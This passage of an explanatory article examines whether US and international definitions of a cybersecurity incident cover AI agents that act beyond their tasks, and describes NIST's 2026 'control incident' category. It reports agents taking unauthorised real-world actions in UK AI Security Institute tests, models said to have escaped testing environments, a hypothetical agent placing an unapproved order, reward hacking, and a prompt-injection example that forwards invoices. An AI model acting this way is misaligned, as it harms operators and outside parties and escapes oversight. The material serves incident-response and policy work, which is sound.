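# Cybersecurity incident definitions and AI agent misbehaviour

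## What counts as a cybersecurity incident, and what an AI agent does

A cybersecurity incident is, broadly, an event that endangers computer systems or the information in them, or that breaks the rules for their use. Governments, standards bodies and companies each write their own definition. The definition a company follows determines whether its security staff treat a strange log entry as a curiosity or an emergency. The people who wrote most of these definitions had attackers in mind.

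An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction at each step. It can send a message, delete a file or place an order without being asked, using a valid account and with no intruder involved. Specialists disagree on whether that is a cybersecurity incident, some other kind of incident or just a fault. When inviting people to a workshop in May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US federal bodies, said that a new class of incidents was emerging. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies named part of that class "control incidents".

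US agencies have written "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" since the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms mean the same thing for now.

### Why the label matters

Security teams receive far more alarms than they can investigate, so they need a rule for deciding which ones deserve a full response. NIST's current guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes how this sorting should work. Monitoring tools collect records of activity on an organisation's systems, and software filters these down to an amount that people can read. Analysts then compare what they know, and what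 they have to assume, with the organisation's written criteria for an incident, and allow for known false alarms. The response plan runs only after someone decides that the activity meets the criteria and declares an incident.

Once an incident is declared, handlers check that it is real, estimate how severe and urgent it is, and rank it against whatever else is going on. They preserve logs and other data as evidence. Executives may have to decide whether to shut down or rebuild a critical service. Lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected systems and outside contractors take on the roles assigned to them in the plan. Nelson and colleagues also advise organisations to write down in advance which roles have the authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. An engineer who normally needs three signatures to disconnect a sales database may therefore be free to do it during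 an incident.

US civilian agencies follow one standard set of steps for responding to incidents and another for vulnerabilities. Both are in the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew up under a presidential order.

Calling an event an incident also has effects outside the organisation. Nelson and colleagues recommend that response teams notify affected third parties, regulators and the police as law, contracts and the organisation's own plan require, and that written procedures specify whom to notify, what to tell them and when. Declaring an incident can therefore set a legal deadline running, although the thresholds differ between laws.

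An overly broad definition of a cybersecurity incident gives the response team more reports than it can handle, and people soon learn to ignore the definition. If the definition is too narrow, an agent's unwanted action goes to the software maintenance queue, where nobody has a duty to preserve the logs or warn the outsider whose system the agent touched.

### Events, adverse events, incidents and breaches

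Four words do most of the sorting, and a small accountancy firm can supply an example of each.

Nelson and colleagues define an event as "any observable occurrence" that involves computing assets. An accountant logging in is an event, even if nothing is wrong.

An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. If a storm cuts the power and a firm's file server goes down, Nelson and colleagues count that as an adverse event. However, they limit their guidance to adverse *cybersecurity* events, which their glossary defines by a "potentially negative impact on cybersecurity". Forty failed attempts to log in to one account at three in the morning would qualify. It often takes further analysis to determine whether such an event is an incident.

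An incident is an event that meets a stated definition and so calls for a response. For example, if someone floods a firm's client portal with junk requests until no client can get in, that is an incident under the definition Nelson and colleagues use. It closely resembles the first example they list.

A breach is an incident in which someone gains unauthorised access to data or systems. For example, someone might trick an accountant into typing her password on a fake page, then use it to open and copy her clients' tax returns. A flood of junk requests is an incident but not a breach, because it lets nobody in. Usage of the term varies, which matters because many notification duties apply specifically to breaches. Nelson and colleagues leave "data breach" undefined and tell organisations to define it according to their own environments and the laws that apply to them.

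### The statutory definition, element by element

Nelson and colleagues take their definition from section 3552(b)(2) of title 44 of the US Code, which Congress enacted as part of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). NIST's online glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* lists other publications with the same wording, including SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls.

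The statutory definition joins two tests with an "or", so an event that meets either one is an incident. The jeopardy test concerns risk to systems and information, and the policy test concerns broken rules. The White House budget office numbered the tests (1) and (2) in memorandum M-17-12, which NIST's glossary quotes, making it clear that they are alternatives.

Both tests start from an "occurrence", a word Congress used instead of "attack" or "intrusion". It doesn't specify who or what caused the event, so it covers a theft, a mistyped command, or a program that overwrites the wrong table.

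To pass the jeopardy test, the occurrence must "actually or imminently" put something at risk, but it need not cause damage. Payroll records exposed to the whole internet are in actual jeopardy even if no stranger ever looks at them. The word "imminently" excludes more remote risks. An older federal definition, in Federal Information Processing Standard 200 (FIPS 200), used "potentially" instead, which covers almost any weakness. A server that lacks its latest security update, for example, is in potential jeopardy, but the danger becomes imminent only when somebody or something is about to exploit the gap. Both wordings are still in use. NIST's glossary lists one publication, SP 800-128, that cites the same section of the US Code for a version with "potentially".

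"Without lawful authority" is the hardest phrase in the definition. An administrator who takes a database offline for maintenance puts its availability at risk, but has the authority to do so and therefore doesn't meet the jeopardy test. A former employee who does the same thing with a password that still works does meet it. The case of someone with valid access who goes beyond the job is less clear, because the statutory definition leaves open whether authority means permission to enter the system or permission for the particular act. The phrase also fits badly with occurrences that have no actor, such as lightning striking a substation. Nobody authorised the strike, but it would be odd to call it unlawful, and Nelson and colleagues place power failures and natural disasters among adverse events in general.

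The risk must be to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of "information or an information system". Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the information can read it. Integrity means that nobody and nothing alters it improperly. Availability means that people can use it when they need it. A stranger who reads a medical file damages confidentiality, a false figure in a ledger damages integrity, and a booking system that crashes damages availability. Security specialists have used these three properties for decades, and they suit data and machines well but other interests less well. For example, an unwanted purchase can cost a company a lot of money without damaging any of the three.

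The policy test does not require any such risk. It covers actual and imminent violations of the law and of an organisation's security policies, security procedures and acceptable use policies, which set out what people may do with its computers. An employee who runs a private business from a work laptop may therefore cause an incident without endangering anything. This half of the definition does not include the words "lawful authority". Unless conduct is illegal, whether it counts under the policy test depends on the organisation's written rules, so the same conduct can be an incident at one firm but not at another. The word "law", which does not appear in the FIPS 200 wording, is very broad because nothing limits it to laws about computers. Read literally, it would cover a spreadsheet full of fraudulent expense claims, though it is hard to imagine a security team reading it that way.

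None of these elements requires an attacker, but all seven examples in SP 800-61 Revision 3 involve one, including botnets, stolen administrator credentials, ransomware and phishing. Much of the guide's advice also assumes an adversary. Handlers should try to identify the threat actors, for instance, and the character of the threat actor is one of the suggested factors for ranking incidents. However, Nelson and colleagues also tell organisations to monitor for "deviations from expected activity", which need not be hostile, and their glossary describes a vulnerability as a weakness that someone may exploit on purpose or that an event may "accidentally trigger". The guide's wording therefore covers more than its examples do, and a responder who has learned the job from the examples will look for an intruder.

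### From Revision 2 to Revision 3

NIST's guidance on the subject goes back to 1991, according to the timeline in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, and SP 800-61 first appeared in 2004. Revision 2, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski et al., 2012), predates the 2014 Act and is based on an earlier law, the Federal Information Security Management Act. It defined an incident only in terms of policy, as a violation or imminent threat of violation of "computer security policies, acceptable use policies ...".

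Under that last item, an organisation with few written rules could still have an incident if somebody departed from what the profession regards as normal practice.

NIST (2025) announced on 3 April 2025 that Revision 3 superseded Revision 2. The new guide added the jeopardy test, added "law" to the list of things an occurrence might violate, and dropped "standard security practices". An occurrence that endangers data without lawful authority now qualifies even if it breaks no written rule, while one that violates only standard security practices may no longer qualify. This is a considerable change for readers who depend on the definition, but the change log at the back of Revision 3 does not mention it, listing a full rewrite, a new focus and a new template.

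The guide's purpose also changed. According to Nelson's slides, the original SP 800-61 helped organisations build a new function, while Revision 3 treats incident response as an integral part of cybersecurity strategy. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two, so the older guide described the work as a cycle of four phases, from preparation through detection and containment to a review afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues spread the work across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. They also left out most of the practical detail on handling incidents, reasoning that it changes too quickly for a fixed document.

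Revision 3 of SP 800-61 does not tie incidents to a particular technology, and such general wording stays useful as technology changes. But it offers little guidance on software that acts on its own, such as an AI agent that emails a stranger. It does list AI, along with privacy and safety, among the related risks that should inform decisions during an incident. NIST has accepted that more is needed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a further update of SP 800-61, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

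### How other definitions draw the line

Another definition in use, from the older federal standard FIPS 200, has a jeopardy test and a policy test much like those in the statute, but omits the words "lawful authority". An administrator's planned shutdown would come close to counting as an incident under this definition.

Version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which a newer version has since replaced, defined an incident as a cybersecurity event that someone had determined "to have an impact on the organization", making response and recovery necessary. Under this definition, harm to an outsider counts only if it also affects the organisation. The definition is somewhat circular, because a team that wants to know whether to respond must first decide whether a response is necessary.

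The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for the most sensitive US government systems, publishes a glossary called CNSSI 4009. Its 2015 edition, which NIST's *cyber incident* entry reproduces, defines a cyber incident as "actions taken" through an information system or network that have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system, a network or the information in it. This definition excludes events that nobody and nothing carried out, such as a lightning strike, but it doesn't consider whether an action was authorized or broke a policy. The glossary defines "incident" separately, with wording adapted from FIPS 200, so whether an event counts can depend on which of the two entries a reader uses.

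Systems engineers use the broadest definition of an incident. NIST's SP 800-160, a guide to building trustworthy systems, follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 in defining an incident as an "anomalous or unexpected event", condition or situation at any point in the life of a project, product, service or system. This suits engineers, who want to hear about every surprise. A security team that used it to declare incidents would have too many to handle, especially with AI agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run.

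ISO/IEC 27035, the international standard on managing information security incidents, defines an incident as one or more related information security events that can harm an organisation's assets or compromise its operations. An information security event is a sign of a possible breach of security or a failure of controls. Article 6 of NIS2, the European Union's 2022 directive on the security of networks and information systems, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that network and information systems provide. Under the directive, an event that could have done so but did not is a "near miss".

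| Definition | Attacker required? | Lack of authority required? | Broken policy required? | Actual damage required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory definition (SP 800-61 Revision 3) | No | Yes for the jeopardy test, no for the policy test | No for the jeopardy test; yes for the policy test, where a breach of law also counts | No, imminent jeopardy or an imminent violation is enough |
| FIPS 200 | No | No | Only for its policy test | No, potential jeopardy is enough |
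| SP 800-61 Revision 2 | No | No | Yes, or a breach of standard security practice | No, an imminent violation is enough |
| Cybersecurity Framework 1.1 | No | No | No | Yes, an impact on the organisation |
| CNSSI 4009-2015, "cyber incident" | No, but someone or something must act | No | No | No, a potential adverse effect is enough |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, through SP 800-160 | No | No | No | No, surprise is enough |
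| ISO/IEC 27035 | No | No | No, though a failure of controls can count | No, the capacity to harm is enough |
| NIS2, Article 6 | No | No | No | Yes, data or services must be compromised |

The second column is the same in every row. The definitions differ on authority, policy and damage, and an ordinary accident shows how those differences affect what counts as an incident. A payroll clerk with valid access runs a clean-up script on the wrong folder and deletes a month of records, which a colleague restores from a backup an hour later. This is fairly clearly an incident under CNSSI 4009, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, ISO/IEC 27035 and NIS2. Under Cybersecurity Framework 1.1, it is one if the firm decides that an hour without the records was an impact. Under Revision 2 of SP 800-61, it is one only if the clerk broke a rule or departed from standard practice. It could meet the statutory definition in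 two ways, both uncertain. The clerk had authority to work in the folder but presumably not to empty it, and the firm may or may not have had a procedure for running scripts.

If the clerk were an AI agent, only the policy test in this analysis would change, because many acceptable use policies cover what employees may do and have no provisions about software.

### What an AI agent is and how it acts

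*Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes an AI agent as a system that carries out actions, uses tools and works through long tasks, often with little or no supervision. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. CISA (2026) noted the growing use of agents in mission-critical environments when it issued joint guidance on them in May with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

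Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce text. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. It surrounds the model with other software, called a harness, and connects the model to tools. A tool is any program, account or service through which the agent acts, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system.

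The process then runs in a loop. The harness gives the model the operator's task and a description of the available tools. The model produces a request, such as to search a mailbox for unpaid invoices. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. This continues until the task ends or something stops it. A person may look at the outcome only after many steps, and by then the agent may have read, changed and sent a great deal.

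Most of the systems that receive these requests admit only valid accounts, and an agent has no account until somebody supplies one. The operator may open a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. An employee may give the agent access to her calendar through OAuth, a common way for one application to act inside another on a user's behalf. Or the agent may hold an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, argues that a deployed agent really acts through these grants and tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point is easy to verify. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop took a similar view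 and called for tighter control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. They also warned that cutting off a single machine may not contain an agent that reaches many connected services.

An AI agent's misbehaviour is hard to recognise when the agent uses borrowed credentials. The receiving system records a valid account doing the kind of thing that account is allowed to do. There is no stolen password or malicious software, and the request may come from a familiar address. An investigator can recognise the misbehaviour only by knowing what task the operator set, which the receiving system's log does not contain.

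That system often belongs to somebody else. An affected third party is an outside person or organisation whose systems or interests are affected by an agent's action. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and found that about half of the incidents affected an outside party. The affected systems included the Australian government's Medicare portal and forms at the US State Department. None of the outside organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. This is one person's tally of what four companies chose to disclose, so it can't be used to estimate how common such events are, but it does show that the consequences can fall on someone other than the operator.

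### Prompt injection and misbehaviour

AI can play several roles in an incident. Nelson notes in his slides that it can be the victim or target of an attack. It can also deceive on behalf of either side, by writing more convincing phishing messages for an attacker or running a decoy system for a defender. All of these cases involve an adversary, and the familiar definitions cover them with little difficulty.

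Prompt injection is harder to classify. An adversary plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows that text as an instruction. Suppose a company uses an agent to sort incoming email, and a stranger sends a message that contains an order to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the stranger's message as text, and it has no wholly reliable way to tell them apart. If the agent forwards the invoices, it does so through a valid account and against the operator's wishes, but an attacker prompted it. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies that wrote the October 2026 definition class such an action as instructed because an adversary directed it.

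Misbehaviour in the stricter sense consists of uninstructed actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. The term implies nothing about motive. Misbehaviour also differs from plain error. If an agent is told to complete a form, entering a wrong figure is an error, while sending the form to a public authority that nobody mentioned is misbehaviour. The line is not always this clear, because no operator lists everything an agent must not do.

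Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, produced clear examples. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes the results, which the institute published in August 2026. Its researchers gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world, 19 in all, without orders from any outsider. Some of these actions affected real online projects and their maintainers, though the investigators found no resulting harm. The researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the agents could do, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often commercial products fail.

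An agent can also misbehave outside a cybersecurity exercise. The same article describes a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. Suppose the operator gives it an ordinary buyer's account, which can do both, and it orders four hundred office chairs. The supplier's system works as designed, every record is accurate, and nobody has read anything they should not have. Under the statutory definition, the order is a cybersecurity incident only if placing it through a valid account jeopardised information or a system "without lawful authority", or if it broke a law or one of the operator's written rules.

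## The case that existing definitions already cover agents

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent had a written security policy that no software account may place an order without a named employee's approval. The agent's order for four hundred chairs would then be a cybersecurity incident under the statutory definition, and nobody would need a new term for it. Defenders of the existing definitions argue that these definitions already cover most agent misbehaviour in this way, and that the problem is how organisations apply them.

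### The argument from the wording

Under the policy test, an occurrence has to break a rule, regardless of who or what caused it or whether it was intentional. If a firm's security policy forbids sending customer records outside the company, emailing them to an outsider violates the policy whether a thief, a careless clerk or an AI agent does it. The test also covers an "imminent threat of violation", so a team that sees an agent attaching the records to a draft can declare an incident before the email is sent.

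The policy test also appeals to defenders because it does not mention lawful authority. A team that relies on it can put off the difficult question of whether a valid account gives an agent authority for a particular act, and only has to compare what the agent did with what the rules allow.

The jeopardy test concerns what happens to information and systems. An agent that deletes a customer database makes it unavailable, and one that overwrites figures in a ledger damages their integrity, just as an intruder would. The operator gave the agent its account, which complicates the question of authority, but defenders of the existing definitions can reply that nobody authorised the deletion. An agent's action also needs to meet only one of the two tests to count as an incident.

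Defenders of the existing definitions can also point to their overlap with the new term "control incident". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) applies that term to significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". A violation of an explicit security policy is already an incident under the policy test. The National Law Review explains that the agencies treat the system as the target in a cybersecurity incident and as the source in a control incident, and accept that the two can overlap. The statutory definition, however, does not mention targets, and its policy test does not mention systems. The agencies' examples from outside the cyber domain include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to external parties. Both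 would already be incidents for an operator with written security rules on payments and messages. The word "implicit" is harder for defenders to account for, because it covers limits that the operator never wrote down.

### Employees who cause damage by accident

Security guidance already deals with trusted people who do harm without meaning to. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider threat as the potential for an insider to use authorised access to an organisation, or knowledge of it, to harm that organisation. The harm can come from "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts" that affect the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the organisation's data, among other things. A second, more formal definition on the same page covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

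CISA divides the unintentional cases into negligence and accident. Negligent employees usually know the rules and ignore them, for example by letting someone follow them through a secure door or dismissing reminders to install security updates. An accidental insider might mistype an email address and send a sensitive document to a competitor. According to CISA, organisations can make such accidents rarer but can't prevent them entirely.

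The definition used by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association, comes even closer to the jeopardy test. It describes an unintentional insider threat as an insider with present or past authorised access who, through action or inaction and without malicious intent, harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or substantially raises the probability of serious harm to them. Authorised access is part of this definition, so an organisation that adopts it cannot dismiss a case because the login was genuine.

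CISA has kept to this approach. In January 2026 it warned of insider threats "whether driven by intent or accident" and advised organisations to assign both kinds to one team with varied expertise, Hansen reported for MeriTalk. It updated its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* that September. According to ExecutiveGov, the guide describes an effective programme as one that controls and tracks access to limit harm from both deliberate and accidental actions.

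An AI agent resembles an accidental insider. It has valid access and no malicious intent, and it can send a contract to the wrong company, as an employee can. If the employee's email is a security matter, the agent's arguably is too. Some security executives already classify agents as insiders. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, SailPoint's security chief, argues that the category now includes "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". Morey Haber, an adviser at BeyondTrust, adds that agents with broad and lasting permissions can expose data or exceed their intended scope without any human intent. Both companies sell products for managing accounts and access, so they benefit if customers accept the argument. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI* also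 groups a careless employee, an agent that shares data beyond its role and an attacker with stolen credentials under one risk, which is trusted access used in ways the organisation never intended.

CISA's own definition of an insider does not cover AI agents, because it is limited to "any person" with authorised access or knowledge. The 2026 guide does discuss AI, but SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine both report that the new material is about people using AI to manipulate or deceive, so it does not cover an agent that causes damage by itself.

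The comparison is also weaker when an agent harms someone other than its operator. Insider guidance is about harm to the organisation that granted the access. When an employee sends a document to a competitor, the employer suffers, but an agent that submits false requests to a stranger's website may not harm its operator at all. Some of the remedies don't apply to agents either. Managers can train an employee, watch for signs of stress or involve human resources, none of which helps with software, though limits on access still work. The accidental insider shows that security teams can handle harm without malice, but it doesn't settle whether a particular agent's action meets the definition of an incident.

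### What practitioners told NIST's workshop

Speakers at NIST's May 2026 workshop disagreed over how much of the existing response process would remain after the arrival of AI, according to the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*.

Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), defended continuity. He argued that responding to incidents with AI systems "is not a new discipline" and that organisations can apply the same planning cycle to new assets, stakeholders and kinds of failure. He used the four phases of the older SP 800-61, and went through what changes in each:

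- In preparation, the organisation adds models, training data and the tools its agents use to its inventory, and arranges to keep records such as prompt logs.
- In detection and analysis, responders learn to recognise unfamiliar failures, including prompt injection and a slow drift in a model's behaviour that sets off no ordinary alarm.
- In containment, they may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, returning to an earlier version of its model and cutting off a store of documents that other systems depend on.
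- In recovery, they work with the engineers and data scientists responsible for the model, who may never have taken part in an incident response.

Saul's reliance on the older four phases does little to weaken his argument, because Nelson and colleagues map those phases onto the newer guide's six functions and tell organisations to use whichever model suits them best.

Kyriakos Lambros, director of AI standards and governance at the security company Zenity, argued that the incident response lifecycle still applies to AI, so responders do not need to start again. But he said each phase has a weakness that agents make worse until current plans stop working.

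The first gap Lambros identifies is in detection, where the signals move into what he calls the model's reasoning layer. Conventional monitoring tools look for signs such as an odd network connection or known malicious software. An agent's departure from its task may show up earlier, in the text the model generates while working out its next step, and a team that doesn't collect that text will miss it.

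The second is in containment. Responders usually isolate a compromised machine by cutting off its part of the network. Lambros argued that with an agent they have to narrow what it is authorised to do instead, for example by withdrawing its right to send email or write to a database. This requires an up-to-date list of everything the agent may do on every service it can reach.

The third is recovery, where Lambros says the team must now produce governance evidence as well as repair the software. He presumably means records showing a manager or auditor what limits applied to the agent, what changed after the incident and who approved putting it back into service.

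The fourth weakness is in forensics, the reconstruction of what happened. Lambros warned that it fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. A model can respond differently when given the same request again, and its operator may have changed the model or its instructions in the meantime. Investigators have a much better chance of recreating what an agent did if someone has already saved the model version, settings, instructions and the material the agent was reading.

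James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, was less confident in the traditional methods. He said they were not designed for AI infrastructure, which he described as complex, short-lived and often unlogged, and he presented a draft framework for investigating attacks on it.

NIST placed all three talks in a session called "AI Under Attack" and held a separate session on misuse and malfunction. Saul wrote of an "asset under attack", and of the failures he listed, only the drift in a model's behaviour plainly needs no adversary. His argument and Lambros's are also about how to respond, so someone could accept both and still want a separate name for agent misbehaviour. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices take roughly that approach. They define a new kind of incident but keep the familiar response stages of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting,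 and refer to the Cybersecurity Framework throughout. So there is good support for keeping the old process, but less for keeping the old definition.

### One team, one plan and one reporting route

Defenders also have a practical argument that does not depend on how anyone reads the statute. When a security team notices that an agent's account is copying files it has never touched before, the team does not yet know whether a thief stole the agent's credentials, an outsider planted an instruction in a document, or the agent went beyond its task unprompted. Booth told SecureWorld that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, human error and a compromised account apart when the credentials are legitimate. With one definition, the team can declare an incident, preserve the logs and suspend the account before it knows the cause. If the cause determined which of two plans applied, the team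 would have to investigate before it knew how to respond.

A second category could also bring a second team with its own training, contact lists and idea of what is urgent. Nelson and colleagues warn against this kind of fragmentation in large organisations, though they don't discuss AI. They accept that a large organisation may need several response teams, but recommend that all of them belong to a single coordinated entity so that procedures stay consistent and information reaches everyone. A single reporting route has similar advantages, because the security team, the AI engineers and the lawyers send their findings to one place, and an affected outsider hears one account of what happened.

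US policy has leaned the same way. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called on NIST to incorporate AI incident response into existing doctrine, best practices and the capabilities of response teams.

A forecast from the research company Gartner also appears to support the existing definitions. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicts that internal violations of company policy will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, and malicious attacks the rest. Many of those violations would already be incidents under the policy test. But the article gives no data behind the figure, and Porter draws a different conclusion from it. He says organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident, and advises them to define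 or redefine the term and write new response plans to match. He also describes a case that neither test handles well, in which an AI system behaves "as it was authorized to" and still creates risk. If the rules also allow the behaviour, it may be neither a violation nor unauthorised.

### When there is no policy to break

The policy test works only if an organisation has a written policy. Many organisations probably have none for agents, although direct evidence is scarce. According to FedScoop, a survey by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency found that 44% of organisations had minimal or no visibility into what AI agents were doing. The figure doesn't measure whether they had policies, but an organisation that can't see its agents' actions is unlikely to have detailed rules for them, and could not easily tell when an agent broke one.

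An existing rule may cover an agent because of how it happens to be worded. If the rule is "Customer records must not leave the company's systems", it applies no matter who or what moves the records. "Employees must not share customer records" covers an agent only if the company treats the agent's conduct as that of the employee who started it. Two firms with the same agent and the same leak could therefore disagree about whether a rule was broken.

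Most of an agent's limits may be set outside any security policy. The purchasing agent's operator might have written "compare offers but do not place orders" in the task instructions. Such a sentence is probably not a security policy, a security procedure or an acceptable use policy, which are the only rules apart from law that the statutory definition mentions. An organisation could solve this by adding a line to its security policy saying that agents may act only within their written instructions. But every departure from an instruction would then be a violation, including writing a six-paragraph summary when the operator asked for five. The security team would have to rank many trivial incidents or set a threshold for how serious a departure must be to count.

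### The CrowdStrike outage

Organisations don't always use a definition as broadly as its wording allows. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, crashed Windows computers around the world. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that the outage hit millions of machines and affected US hospitals to varying degrees. It called the outage "non-malicious" and said an undetected error in a configuration update had caused it. Major airlines, media organisations and police forces also went offline, according to NBC Bay Area. Hetzner (2024) in *Fortune* called it the biggest global IT outage in history.

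An enormous number of people had just lost availability, one of the three properties in the jeopardy test. Yet CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote on the day of the outage, "This is not a security incident or a cyberattack". Associated Press' *Cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike said an issue that has caused major disruptions* (2024) carried this position in its headline. In a later statement, quoted by Quartz, he said that it was "not a security or cyber incident" and that customers "remain fully protected". Many customers could not use their computers, so he evidently meant that they were protected from attackers.

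Kurtz's words are defensible under the statutory definition. Customers had installed Falcon and allowed CrowdStrike to update it, so the company could argue that it acted with authority and that the jeopardy test did not apply. Critics could reply that nobody authorised an update that would crash the machines. Article 6 of the EU's NIS2 directive has no authority test, so the loss of availability would have been enough to make the outage an incident.

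One company's statement during a crisis is weak evidence of how the profession uses a term. Kurtz was not giving a legal opinion, and he had good reasons to reassure people that no attacker was at work. Still, CrowdStrike is a security company, and its staff know that availability is part of security. If its chief executive can separate a "defect" from a "security incident" after an outage on that scale, an operator whose agent has deleted a customer's files can do the same. Five days later, the company published what the AHA described as a preliminary "post-incident report", so it apparently accepted calling the outage an "incident", but not a "security incident".

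### Writing policies instead of definitions

Defenders of the existing definitions can concede both problems and still hold their position. An organisation that has no policy for its agents should write one, and responders who reserve the word "incident" for attacks need better training and examples. A new definition would not fix either problem, because an organisation that ignores half of the present definition could just as easily ignore a new one. Policies are also quicker to change, since a company can adopt a rule for its agents this month, while changing the US Code requires an act of Congress.

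Nelson and colleagues expect an organisation's incident response policy to define "cybersecurity incidents" and related terms, state whom and what it applies to, and explain how to judge severity. An organisation could name agents in those passages to bring them into scope. A separate policy for agents might list the accounts each one may use, the actions that need a person's approval and the outside systems it must leave alone. It could also set the threshold for an incident so that the overlong summary does not count as one. The purchasing agent's operator could have covered the chair order in one sentence of such a policy, and could have prevented the order by giving the agent an account that could not buy anything.

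This is good advice whichever definition prevails, but it leaves the operator to decide what counts as an incident. A company with strict rules will record many more incidents than one with vague rules, even if their agents behave identically, so comparing their figures would reveal little. A company that dislikes reporting incidents would also have a reason to keep its rules loose. The jeopardy test and the law limit how far it can go, since no internal policy can make it lawful to break into someone else's server. But they are little help to the furniture supplier, who has four hundred chairs to take back and no influence over the operator's rules.

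## The case for a separate category of incident

The definition of an AI incident that CISA adopted in January 2025 would not help the furniture supplier. It appeared in a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership through which CISA and private companies plan for cyberattacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, quotes it. The definition drops the policy test. It keeps the jeopardy test, including the words "without lawful authority", but limits it to risks to an AI system, another system that the AI system "enabled and/or created", or the information that either of them holds.

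The purchasing agent's order for four hundred chairs falls outside the JCDC definition because the agent neither enabled nor created the supplier's ordering system. An agent's deletion of files on a stranger's server falls outside it too. The definition does not mention attackers, and an agent that corrupted its own records might meet it, but every example Raunak and Cihon list under it is an attack on AI. People who want a separate category of incident base their argument on this gap.

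JCDC had tried a slightly different wording in June 2024, at CISA's first exercise on AI incidents. The version quoted by SecurityWeek did not include "without lawful authority", but it required an incident to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and to need intervention. The playbook's definition has no such threshold. In both versions, the AI system is what needs protecting.

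Nelson lists roles that AI can play in an incident. The victim or target fits the playbook's definition, and he marked the deceiver as outside it. He did not mark the "force-multiplier", which might run a whole campaign for an attacker or detect intrusions for a defender, as either inside or outside. The deceiver and the force-multiplier both work for an attacker or a defender. The list has no role for an agent that works for its operator and goes beyond its task, which is the behaviour that the agencies would define five months later.

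He also asked which example incidents would justify new guidance, and examples soon emerged. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that several leading AI companies said during the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped testing environments.

### The two categories of May 2026

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon, both of NIST, proposed sorting AI incidents into two categories. The first, which they called "AI under attack", consists of AI cybersecurity incidents, for which they borrowed the JCDC definition. Their examples include prompt injection, model theft and tampering with training data. The second consists of AI-induced incidents, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. They described AI as the "object" of the first kind, because someone acts on the system, and the "subject" of the second, because the system itself acts.

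The second category is very broad. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include a criminal who gets a model's help in making a biological weapon and a state that runs cyber operations through many accounts with one AI provider. Their examples of malfunction include invented facts, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, failures in critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success. A help-desk agent judged by the number of complaints it closes, for example, might close them all unread.

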